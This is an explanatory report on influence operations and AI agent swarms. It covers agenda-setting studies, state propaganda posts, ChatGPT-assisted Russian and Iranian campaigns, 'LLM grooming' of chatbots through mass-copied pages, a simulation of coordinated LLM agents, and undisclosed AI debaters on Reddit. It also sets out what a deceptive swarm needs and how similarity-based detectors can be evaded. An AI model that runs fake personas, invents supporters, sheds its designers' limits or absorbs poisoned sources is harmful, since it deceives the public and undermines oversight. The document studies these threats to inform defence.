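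The same review calls the evidence for agenda setting mixed but supportive on the whole, especially for subjects that most people don't encounter directly, such as foreign policy. Between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third, while the crime rate fell. Public concern closely tracked the amount of crime coverage in Texas newspapers (a correlation of 0.70), but the correlation can't rule out that editors were also following their readers.

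In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (1982), Iyengar, Peters and Kinder edited newscasts to test whether coverage changes which problems viewers consider important. Residents of New Haven, Connecticut, came to an office at Yale on several days in a row to watch what they thought was the previous evening's newscast, into which the researchers had spliced old stories. In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in American defence, 18 minutes in all, and 15 people saw none. Defence rose from sixth to second in the first group's ranking of eight national problems and stayed at about the same rank in the second group's.

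In the second experiment, stories about pollution moved the problem from fifth to second in importance. Stories about inflation had no effect, probably because people already rated its importance at 18.5 out of 20. The two experiments had only 72 participants in total, and the researchers assigned whole viewing sessions to each version of the news, so they had fewer independent comparisons than that number suggests. They also measured importance just one day after the last broadcast.

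### Succeeding without persuading anyone

Iyengar and colleagues also found that the problems featured in the newscasts counted for more when people judged President Carter's overall performance. They call this **priming**. Suppose Paul gives his mayor 8 out of 10 for schools and 3 out of 10 for water, and averages the two:

overall rating = w × 8 + (1 − w) × 3, where w is the weight he gives to schools

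If schools have 70% of the weight, the mayor gets 6.5. After a month of hearing about meters, Paul might give schools only 30%, and the mayor would fall to 4.5. A rival could therefore benefit from the meter story without changing Paul's opinion of the mayor's record on schools or water.

A campaign can also change who speaks. Suppose 600 residents already dislike the meters, and 2% of them complain online in a normal week. If a newspaper story raises that to 6%, the forum gets complaints from 36 people instead of 12. Anyone who judges public opinion by the forum will think the meters have become less popular, even though they haven't.

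### What three small articles can do

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, measured how much news stories get people talking. They persuaded 33 mostly small American outlets to let them decide when certain articles would appear. For each trial, the researchers chose a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate, and two to five outlets agreed on a subject within that area and wrote articles about it. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar and chose at random which week would get the articles. They compared weeks rather than people because anyone in the country could see the articles. They ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016.

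On the first day, Twitter posts about the whole policy area rose by 19.4%. Over the week, the articles led to 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of an ordinary day's posts or about 10% of the week's. The effect had nearly disappeared by the sixth day. About 3,300 additional people joined in on the first day, so the increase didn't come only from the usual people posting more. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and for users with many or few followers.

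Each trial added about three articles, so one article in a small outlet produced roughly 4,500 posts. An operator would need about 1,300 fake accounts, each posting ten times, to create the same 13,166 posts in a week, and would still have to bring real people into the conversation.

The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the side that the articles took. King, Schneer and White note that individuals may not have changed their views. People who already agreed with the articles may have become more likely to post.

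These figures come from fairly quiet news weeks and from articles that could wait, so they may not apply to breaking news. A Twitter post also doesn't show that its author now considers the subject more important. The national conversation about policy is small, and the effect was about a hundredth the size of Twitter's reaction to a new episode of the television drama Scandal. Larger outlets can probably do more. When the New York Times reported that fracking could affect drinking water, discussion of water quality rose by over 300% for a day, although that comparison did not involve random assignment.

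### Changing the subject

The water company could use agenda setting to defend itself. Suppose the town's forum gets 100 posts a day, 20 of them about the meters. If Paul reads 20 posts at random, he will see about four on the meters. If the company's accounts add 300 posts a day about the summer fair, he will see about one. The company doesn't have to answer any complaints, and answering them might have given people another reason to discuss them.

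China's government seems to have used this tactic. Journalists and academics widely believed that its undercover commenters, nicknamed the "50-cent party" after their rumoured fee, argued with critics online. King, Pan and Roberts checked this belief in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017), using leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. Commenters had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit, and the researchers recovered 43,757 posts from 2013 and 2014. Government agencies, including the district's sports and tax bureaus, had contributed over 99% of them. The researchers looked for signs of automation and concluded that people had written the posts.

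In a random sample of 200 posts, none argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. The researchers estimate that about 80% of the full set was cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary heroes. Commenters might have reported only the posts they expected the office to like, so the researchers also collected 167,977 posts directly from accounts named in the emails. Cheerleading made up 51% of these, and argument made up 6%.

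The timing of the posts suggests they were meant to distract. After riots in Shanshan, in the western region of Xinjiang, the office sent an email at 5:30 p.m. highlighting three popular posts about the violence. By 8 p.m. it reported hundreds of new posts about subjects such as local economic development. Another 3,500 posts, on topics such as good governance, came immediately after a railway explosion in Urumqi, the region's capital.

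Other bursts fit this explanation less well. The largest, with more than 18,000 posts about veterans and martyrs, came during a national festival for honouring the dead, when such posts would hardly change the subject. King, Pan and Roberts argue that officials expect protests around holidays and political meetings, so these posts may have been a precaution. But the two bursts that directly followed violence contain only about a tenth of all the posts. The researchers also inferred the purpose from the content and timing, and did not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

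They estimate that officials across China produced 448 million such posts in 2013. This figure is probably too high by their own method, which scales up from one district and uses two different counts of internet users in the surrounding province. Using either count throughout would give about 328 million. Even the higher estimate includes only 212 million posts on commercial sites, out of about 80 billion posts a year, or one in 380. (The paper gives one in 178, which seems to include posts on government sites as well.)

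If officials had spread these posts evenly, hardly anyone would have noticed them. Any effect must have come from concentrating them at particular times and places. Over half were comments on government websites. A number of accounts too small to matter on a national platform can therefore be enough to push a subject out of view on one busy page for an evening.

### How does a fake story get into real news?

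Researchers have studied what sets the media's agenda much less than how the media set the public's, according to Weaver, McCombs and Shaw. An operator trying to influence the media's agenda can push a phrase onto a trending list, as in Turkey, and hope that journalists notice. It can promote an institute whose experts reporters might quote, a tactic that OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes. It can also send an editor a finished article. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) reports that accounts probably based in China used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles that news sites in Latin America then published.

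Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, calls this **narrative laundering**. As a story passes from one outlet to the next, each new audience sees a more respectable source and is less likely to find the original.

One case from October 2026 is the Iranian operation that OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Bogus Bylines", which planted articles and posted comments in bulk. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators invented seven authors and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. Small outlets around the world published almost 100 of them. One outlet, the Middle East Monitor, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors.

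Some of these placements were easier to get than they sound. One author posted on the American site Daily Kos, in a community section where anyone can publish without staff review. Elsewhere, the writing had to satisfy an editor, which Linvill thinks an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago. ChatGPT's main contribution may have been convincing prose for seven people rather than a large volume of text.

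The Russian operation, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", relied on AI even less. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also seem to have controlled a research centre in Latin America through an invented person. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local staff, rather than an AI, produced much of what it published, and that the staff apparently didn't know who they were working for.

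The operation's most successful hoax began in May 2026 with an email to schools in Peru. According to the operators' own reports, they used a fake address to pose as a regional education authority and asked the schools to hold activities about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish outlet then covered it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

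By the time the story reached Poland, a school really had held the event, so a journalist who checked would have confirmed the story's central fact. The reason for the event was false, which was much harder to detect from Warsaw than from Lima.

OpenAI rated this operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, the first time it had given that rating, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five operations OpenAI exposed scored above 2. But the high rating rests on one politician's response, which doesn't show how many people heard the story or believed it. The operators also had a reason to exaggerate to their superiors, and OpenAI found that they had claimed credit for some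 events they did not cause.

### What are extra accounts worth?

OpenAI looked into the impact of the campaigns that these operators described, and those that placed stories in established outlets appeared to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This compares only a few campaigns, with different subjects and budgets. Published articles are also easier for investigators to find than scattered comments, and reaching people is not the same as influencing them. Still, the result fits a remark by Ben Nimmo, then an investigator at OpenAI, who told reporters in 2024 that AI could help operators produce more content but not put it in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public, 2024).

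A new account starts with no audience. To find accounts that existed only to post government propaganda, King, Pan and Roberts looked for ones with ten followers or fewer. A thousand such accounts have at most 10,000 followers combined, and some of those followers may be other fake accounts. A small newspaper, by contrast, already has readers, who may include other journalists.

For agenda setting, extra accounts probably matter most before a real outlet picks up the story. They can get a phrase onto a trending list, or create the appearance of public anger for a reporter who is looking for it. A few additional authors also help, because an editor may grow suspicious of one stranger who offers twenty articles but not of four who offer five each. After publication, the outlet's readers do most of the spreading, and another thousand accounts may add little.

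This applies only to getting a subject discussed. An operator who wants Paul to think that most of his neighbours are angry still needs enough accounts to pass for them. The Iranian operation's bulk comments may have served that purpose, while its articles supplied the subject.

### Writing for chatbots

The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies its articles across hundreds of web domains, but its sites are awkward to use and get little traffic. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is aimed mainly at the software that collects web pages for AI systems, rather than human readers, a strategy they call "LLM grooming".

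The pages could influence a chatbot's answers in two ways. A developer might include them in a model's training data, and the model might then absorb their claims. Or a chatbot might find them when it searches the web to answer a question. The second way is faster because it doesn't require training a new model, and it leaves a visible trace if the chatbot cites its sources.

In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time, according to *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence* (Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka, 2026). The think tank Demos later studied another Russian source, an outlet under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of 3,000 answers supported or amplified the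 outlet's claims, another 31% used them without mentioning the source, and 52% rebutted them.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest rate. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no coverage by mainstream sources (a **data void**). Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers on contested topics.

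For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election and counted how often the assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence. They found much lower rates in some languages.

| Audit | What it asked about | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | Answers that repeated the claims | 33% |
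| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet | Answers that supported or amplified the claims | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Contested topics with little mainstream coverage | Answers that repeated contested or false claims | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, November 2026 | The Latvian election | Answers that cited hostile-state sources | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

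These percentages don't measure the same thing. An assistant can cite a Russian site to correct it, and it can repeat a claim without citing anyone. The choice of questions matters even more. Suppose 5% of the questions people ask fall into a data void, and a chatbot repeats propaganda in 70% of its answers there and 2% of its answers elsewhere. An audit of the voids would find propaganda in 70% of answers, while an audit of everyday questions would find it in about 5%. Both figures would be accurate, but only the second would measure how often an ordinary user meets the problem.

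The Latvian results suggest that how the assistants retrieve information matters more than any election campaign. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to retrieval, and citations of hostile-state sources did not increase as the vote approached. But a network that publishes constantly wouldn't necessarily cause an increase before an election, so the results don't rule out influence by the Pravda network.

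Mass duplication may also have more effect in a data void. Suppose a chatbot reads ten pages on a subject. If reliable outlets have published only two, eight copies of a Russian article could fill the remaining places, whereas if they have published two hundred, the copies have to compete with all of them. Copying an article to many domains also makes it harder to block with a list of excluded sites, the remedy GDI suggests. Researchers would need to vary the number of copies while keeping the subject and the reliable coverage the same to find out how much duplication adds.

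Chatbot users usually choose the subject, so flooding a chatbot with articles is a poor way to set an agenda. Flooding becomes more useful once something else has raised the subject. An invented story starts out in a data void, because no reliable outlet has written about an event that didn't happen. If Paul reads about the meters in the local paper and asks a chatbot whether the story is true, the chatbot may find little except the operator's comments and the article based on them.

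## What would AI agents need in order to use these mechanisms?

Suppose the operator in Paul's town wants to keep forty accounts active for a month, push their posts up the forum's rankings and interest the local paper. Someone has to remember what each account has said, decide what it does next and notice what is working, and an AI swarm would do most of this work.

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that meets five conditions:

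- The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
- They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses.
- They operate with little human oversight.
- They can work across several platforms.

None of these conditions requires the agents to be especially persuasive. Most are matters of degree, so it isn't clear whether a network would qualify if a person approved its plan every week.

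Parts of this already exist. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which language models changed deep-seated beliefs, deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns of four countries, and the Pravda network's mass copying of articles. Simpler bots have long reposted messages to fake agreement. The rest is a projection in which one operator could run thousands of personas, test millions of variations on a message, and keep agents in a community long enough to change how its members talk. Schroeder and colleagues call their account of the harm to democracy conditional, and they do not describe a real campaign that met all five conditions.

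### Which abilities does each mechanism need?

| Mechanism | Separate, believable identities | Memory over weeks | Shared plan | Access to accounts | Learning from feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake consensus | Essential | Essential if people meet the accounts repeatedly | Essential | Many | Helpful |
| Vote manipulation | Only enough to satisfy the platform | Not needed | Essential | Many | Slightly helpful |
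| Repetition | Not needed | Helpful | Not needed | One is enough | Helpful |
| Committed minority | Essential if one operator runs several members | Essential | Essential | A sufficient share of the group | Can do harm |
| Agenda setting | A few | Helpful | Essential | A few, or one outlet | Very helpful |

Vote manipulation requires the least, because agents only need to know which post to vote for and when. For repetition, a record of who has already seen the claim would help agents space out their posts.

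Fake consensus is harder because forty fake neighbours have to sound like forty different people, and each has to stay consistent over time. If one of them complains in April about the cost of washing for three children, she can't say in June that she lives alone.

Adapting to replies can weaken a committed minority, which depends on its agents not giving in. But it helps with agenda setting, where an operator can notice which pitches editors answer and send more like them.

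Good writing matters for believable identities and for pitches to editors. The other columns mostly cover record-keeping, timing and persistence. An agent that argues well but forgets what its accounts said last week would be worse at faking a consensus than a less persuasive agent that keeps good records.

### How long can agents work alone?

The best-known measure of sustained work is the **time horizon**, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model is expected to complete at a given success rate, often 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public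 models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

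A horizon measures an amount of human work, not how long an agent can keep running. A resident who spends five minutes a day on the forum spends two and a half hours there in a 30-day month. Forty such accounts would take 100 hours of work, almost four times the longest horizon. But that work divides into 1,200 five-minute sessions, so it should be much easier than a 100-hour software project, as long as something keeps the sessions consistent. An ordinary database could do much of that.

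The ability to work over long periods therefore matters less for running the accounts than for managing the campaign, which involves setting the plan, fixing whatever breaks and deciding when to change course. If a human operator does this work, the agents can be much less capable.

Reliability is a bigger problem for the accounts. If each session has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake that gives the account away, a single account has a 97% chance of getting through the month, but the chance that all forty do is only 30%. A programmer can find and fix a bug by testing before anyone else sees it, but a neighbour may take a screenshot of a mistaken comment before it can be corrected.

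Software tasks leave out other difficulties too. A computer can check the answer to most of them, but it is hard to check whether someone has changed their mind. An operator can count likes, but the experiments on votes show that likes may rise because more people saw a post. Agents that learn from likes could therefore get better at attracting attention without getting better at changing beliefs. Software tasks also don't usually include neighbours who ask the agent which street it lives on, or a platform that is trying to remove it.

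Models do worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although newer models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's tasks, which are easier to check.

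The gap may be large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with company data on real internal work. At an 80% success rate, he puts the extrapolated horizons at 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. These are research tasks, so the same ratios may not apply to influence campaigns, but it would be unwise to assume that an agent with a 27-hour horizon could run a 27-hour campaign.

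### Ten agents promoting a candidate

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested coordination more directly, in a simulated social network. They told ten agents to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only those ten knew at the start. Another 40 agents played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 agents leaned towards the campaign's views and half against. All 50 ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model well behind today's best.

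The simulation lasted 50 rounds. In each, agents saw up to 100 posts, half from accounts they followed and half from others, and could post, comment, re-share or follow. The researchers compared three levels of coordination and ran each one three times:

- With a **common goal**, the campaign agents knew the aim but not who else shared it.
- With **teammate awareness**, they also knew who their teammates were.
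- With **collective decision-making**, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies. A separate agent then combined the proposals into a ranked list of five for everyone to follow.

| Measure | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decision-making | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the campaign agents' re-shares that went to one another | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
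| Similarity of posts (1 = same meaning) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Overlap in what pairs of agents re-shared (1 = identical) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |
| Comments by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | – |

Even when agents had only a common goal, 82% of their re-shares went to teammates, compared with about 18% if they had picked accounts at random. The hashtag may explain much of this. Only the team knew it at first, so agents looking for posts to promote would have found their teammates through it without a list of names.

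Orlando and colleagues emphasise that campaign agents coordinated nearly as much when they only knew who their teammates were as when they also discussed strategy. This is true of how the campaign agents treated each other, but less so of their effect on ordinary agents. Ordinary agents' re-shares rose by 0.27 per post when the campaign agents knew their teammates and by 0.44 when they also planned together, so knowing their teammates accounted for about three-fifths of the full increase.

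It's also unclear how much of the coordination arose without instructions. According to the main text, the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but the appendix says the teammate prompt added "explicit instructions for coordination". The agents may have supported one another partly because of those instructions.

The effect on ordinary agents was otherwise modest. Better coordination brought more re-shares but no more comments, and the audience did not become more diverse. Over 80% of agents that already leaned towards the campaign took up the hashtag after ten or fewer exposures, while opponents needed many more. The researchers point out that using a hashtag doesn't imply agreeing with it. The experiment had only three runs per level and used one model for every agent, so it shows that agents can coordinate on a simple task but doesn't show how people would respond.

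### What does an account cost?

Most large platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account. This is meant to tie each account to a real phone, but there is a market for these verifications. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduces an index of their daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

The average verification cost $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US during the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). It cost $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo identification. Average prices also varied by platform, from $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

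This table applies the UK and Japanese averages to the number of accounts that would make up 25% of a group, the share that overturned a convention in Centola and colleagues' naming experiment.

| Real members | Accounts needed | Verification at the UK price | Verification at the Japanese price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67 | $7 | $330 |
| 10,000 | 3,334 | $333 | $16,400 |
| 10 million | 3.3 million | $333,000 | $16.4 million |

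Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers behind the index, calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). They are certainly trivial for a local forum, but an order for millions of accounts would probably push the price up. Some purchases also fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. At 21%, an operator needs nearly five attempts on average for each working account.

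Prices also seem to respond to demand from political campaigns. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where users can see which country a phone number comes from. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram, where an account from one country can easily pass as local in another. They didn't observe who was buying, so influence campaigns are a plausible but unproven explanation for the increase.

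These figures cover only the cost of passing a phone check, and an account's history and reputation take time to build. If a platform removes half of an operator's 67 accounts, the operator can replace them for a few dollars, but the new accounts will have no history with other users. Removal is therefore a much greater threat to a fake community than to a batch of fake votes.

### When is similarity suspicious?

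Methods for detecting coordinated accounts generally search for behaviour too similar to be independent. Suppose 10,000 posts circulate in a week, and each account re-shares 20 of them at random. Two accounts would have 0.04 posts in common on average (20 × 20 ÷ 10,000), and the chance of their having five or more in common is below one in a billion. Even among 10,000 accounts, which form about 50 million pairs, we would expect no pair to match that closely by chance.

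But people don't choose posts at random. If residents all pick their 20 from the same 50 popular posts, two strangers will have eight in common on average. The test can rule out coincidence, but it can't distinguish an operator from other common causes. Forty real neighbours might complain on the same morning because their bills arrived that day. Their wording might match because a residents' association sent them all a template, or because they all asked the same chatbot to polish it.

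Those neighbours would be coordinated in some sense, but they could still provide forty separate pieces of evidence if each had checked their own bill. A detector that measures only similarity would treat them like forty accounts with one owner. Schroeder and colleagues accept that a swarm is hard to tell from a genuine grassroots campaign, which often comes in bursts.

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the groups it flags if fake campaigns are rare. Suppose a platform examines 10,000 groups of accounts that behave alike, and a hidden operator runs 100 of them. The detector catches 90 of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 genuine groups, which is 198. More than two-thirds of the 288 flagged groups are then genuine. A stricter setting might catch only 60 fake groups and wrongly flag 10 genuine ones. That would be much fairer to real campaigners, but 40 fake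 campaigns would continue.

Detection looks easier than this in Orlando and colleagues' simulation. The campaign agents' posts scored about 0.9 for similarity, against just over 0.6 for ordinary agents' posts. Closer coordination also left more traces. When the campaign agents planned collectively instead of only sharing a goal, ordinary agents re-shared their posts 59% more, but the overlap in what the campaign agents re-shared also rose by a quarter. However, the ordinary agents weren't running a campaign of their own. A harder and more useful test would include a group of real supporters who promote the same candidate with the same hashtag.

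Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to produce more varied behaviour than older bots, which would make similarity between accounts a weaker sign of coordination. They don't expect any detector to stop every campaign, and think the realistic aim is to make campaigns more complicated, more expensive and more likely to be discovered. They want platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for correcting mistakes. Platforms may not be eager to look, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

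### Would suspicious users stop a swarm?

Users can notice things that a platform's software misses. Lee and Lee's participants grew suspicious of AI agents that sounded scripted. Paul may notice that nobody on his street knows the woman with three children. Local knowledge should make it harder to keep up the pretence of being a neighbour than of being a fan of a television series.

General suspicion is less helpful, because it also lowers trust in real people. In the earlier example, Paul should heavily discount ten matching complaints if he thinks there is even a 1% chance that a single operator is behind them all. If the complaints are real, he will seriously underestimate the problem.

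Some operators might be content with that. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that exposing a campaign can spread as much confusion as the campaign would have, and that people may accuse genuine users of being bots to discredit them. For example, a water company with faulty meters could discredit complaints without creating any fake customers, by persuading the town that the angry customers were fake. Schroeder and colleagues also see signs that distrust could send people to smaller groups and accountable news outlets, where an unknown account has less influence.

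### Whose aims would the agents pursue?

An agent can work for months without supervision and still pursue exactly what its operator wanted. Most evidence on AI influence campaigns concerns agents or models whose goals were set by people. For example, Orlando and colleagues set the goal in a prompt, and people ran the Russian and Iranian operations that used ChatGPT.

Directed agents may still choose their own methods. In the simulation, the agents discussed tactics and settled on three that human propagandists also use: boosting posts that were already doing well, keeping to a common message, and approaching receptive users. A water company might ask its agents to improve the reputation of its meters without saying how. If the agents invent satisfied customers, they have chosen to deceive in pursuit of the company's aim. We can't tell from the simulation how likely this is, because its prompt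 described an influence campaign from the outset.

Agents with aims of their own would need a reason to want public opinion to change, access to accounts and some way of finding allies. The simulation is relevant only to finding allies. If several agents already had the same aim, just recognising one another might produce much of the coordination they needed. Neither Orlando and colleagues nor Schroeder and colleagues tested whether agents would adopt such an aim, so we can't judge from their work how likely that is. Schroeder and colleagues do speculate that loosely governed groups of agents could develop their own norms and abandon the limits their designers set.

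Agents can also influence a group without aiming to, as in Chen and colleagues' shape-describing game. Those agents all used the same model, so their wording was similar from the start, and a detector could easily misclassify that similarity as planned.

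## What have AI-run accounts done on live platforms, and did it change opinion?

Suppose the operator in Paul's town sends the client a report at the end of the month. It counts 1,200 comments about the water meters (the campaign's **activity**) and 3,000 residents who saw at least one of them (its **reach**). Neither number measures the campaign's **effect**, which is how many residents think worse of the meters than they would have without the campaign.

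A campaign's activity is fairly easy to count. Its reach is harder to measure because some viewers and followers may be fake, and its effect is the hardest because measuring it requires a comparison with people the campaign didn't influence. Most reports on AI-run accounts describe activity, some estimate reach, and very few address effect. The most careful attempt to measure a real campaign's effect looked at a campaign that predates today's language models.

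### Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tracked 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 election. The polling company YouGov surveyed them three times between April and the end of October, then asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers also collected 1.2 billion posts from every account these users followed, and used Twitter's lists to identify those from Russian accounts. This let them check whether users with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their views more than others.

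The most exposed 1% of users accounted for 70% of all exposures to Russian posts, and the top 10% accounted for 98%. Judging by the study's totals, the roughly 15 people in the top 1% averaged about 140 Russian posts a day in their feeds, while the least exposed 90% had about ten each in eight months. Self-described strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

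The researchers asked about eight issues, such as the border wall and tariffs on China, and about political ideology. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions or in how far apart people thought the candidates were. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. They could not rule out smaller effects, and a large field experiment on issue advertisements, which they cite for comparison, found an effect of about 0.01.

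Exposure to Russian posts was also unrelated to voting. The estimated change in support for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. One measure also counted people who abandoned their candidate for a third party or didn't vote, but the study did not test turnout separately.

Even the top of that interval would be a small effect nationally. About 21% of American adults used Twitter, so if the campaign moved 0.78% of them from Clinton to Trump and affected nobody else, it would have moved about 0.16% of all voters. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them would have changed by about 0.33 points. That is more than Trump's margin in Michigan, about 0.23 points, but less than half his margins in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and Clinton needed all three states to win. (This assumes that Twitter users voted at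 the same rate as other people and were spread evenly across the states.)

Eady and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. They knew which posts could have appeared in someone's feed, but not which ones the person read. They examined only Twitter posts, and not any images or videos attached to them. Exposure also wasn't random, so people who saw many Russian posts may have differed from the others in ways the repeated surveys could not correct for.

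### What this comparison could not detect

A more basic problem is that the study compared more exposed users with less exposed ones, so it couldn't detect an effect that both groups shared. Suppose Russian accounts had helped push a story into the national news, and the coverage moved everyone two points towards Trump. The study would have found no effect, because heavily exposed users would have moved just as much as people who had never seen a Russian post. The study therefore tested whether reading the posts changed people's minds, but couldn't test agenda setting.

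Its figures on scale are still relevant to that question. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, 106 from national news outlets and 35 from politicians. Accounts that supply such a small share of political posts are unlikely to set a national agenda through volume alone. But they might do it by reaching a few journalists, much as a few articles in small outlets started thousands of conversations in King, Schneer and White's experiment. By election day, 75% to 80% of exposures to foreign campaigns' posts came through retweets, mostly by ordinary people.

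The campaign may also have damaged trust in elections. Eady and colleagues suggest that its largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, leading them to question whether Trump's presidency was legitimate. The study didn't measure this either. But this distrust comes from learning about the campaign rather than reading its posts, so a campaign that failed could cause as much distrust as one that worked, once people found out about it. If so, there is little reason to expect better-written posts or more capable accounts to cause more of it.

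The result is therefore strong evidence that this campaign did not directly change opinions on Twitter by much, but it supports few conclusions beyond that. The accounts also mostly broadcast to strangers, whereas AI agents can hold conversations. One experiment tested what happens when they do.

### AI debaters on Reddit

On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they can award it a **delta**. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran 34 AI-operated accounts without telling anyone there. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments.

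Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, describe how the system worked. For each post, it generated sixteen possible replies. A language model then judged them in a tournament, and the system posted the winner after a random delay. There were three kinds of reply:

- Generic replies came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 405B.
- Personalised replies came from the same models, but other models had first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.
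- "Community aligned" replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users in April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university's lead researcher received a formal warning, and the draft paper with the results was withdrawn.

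Publicly reported totals range from 6 to 12 deltas per account. A delta is much better evidence of an effect than a like, because the person giving it is saying that their view has changed. But the totals don't show how many deltas these people would have given to human commenters if the AI accounts had not posted. Users of r/ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments, so they are probably easier to persuade than people who haven't. Without the withdrawn results, there is no good estimate of how much opinion change the AI accounts added.

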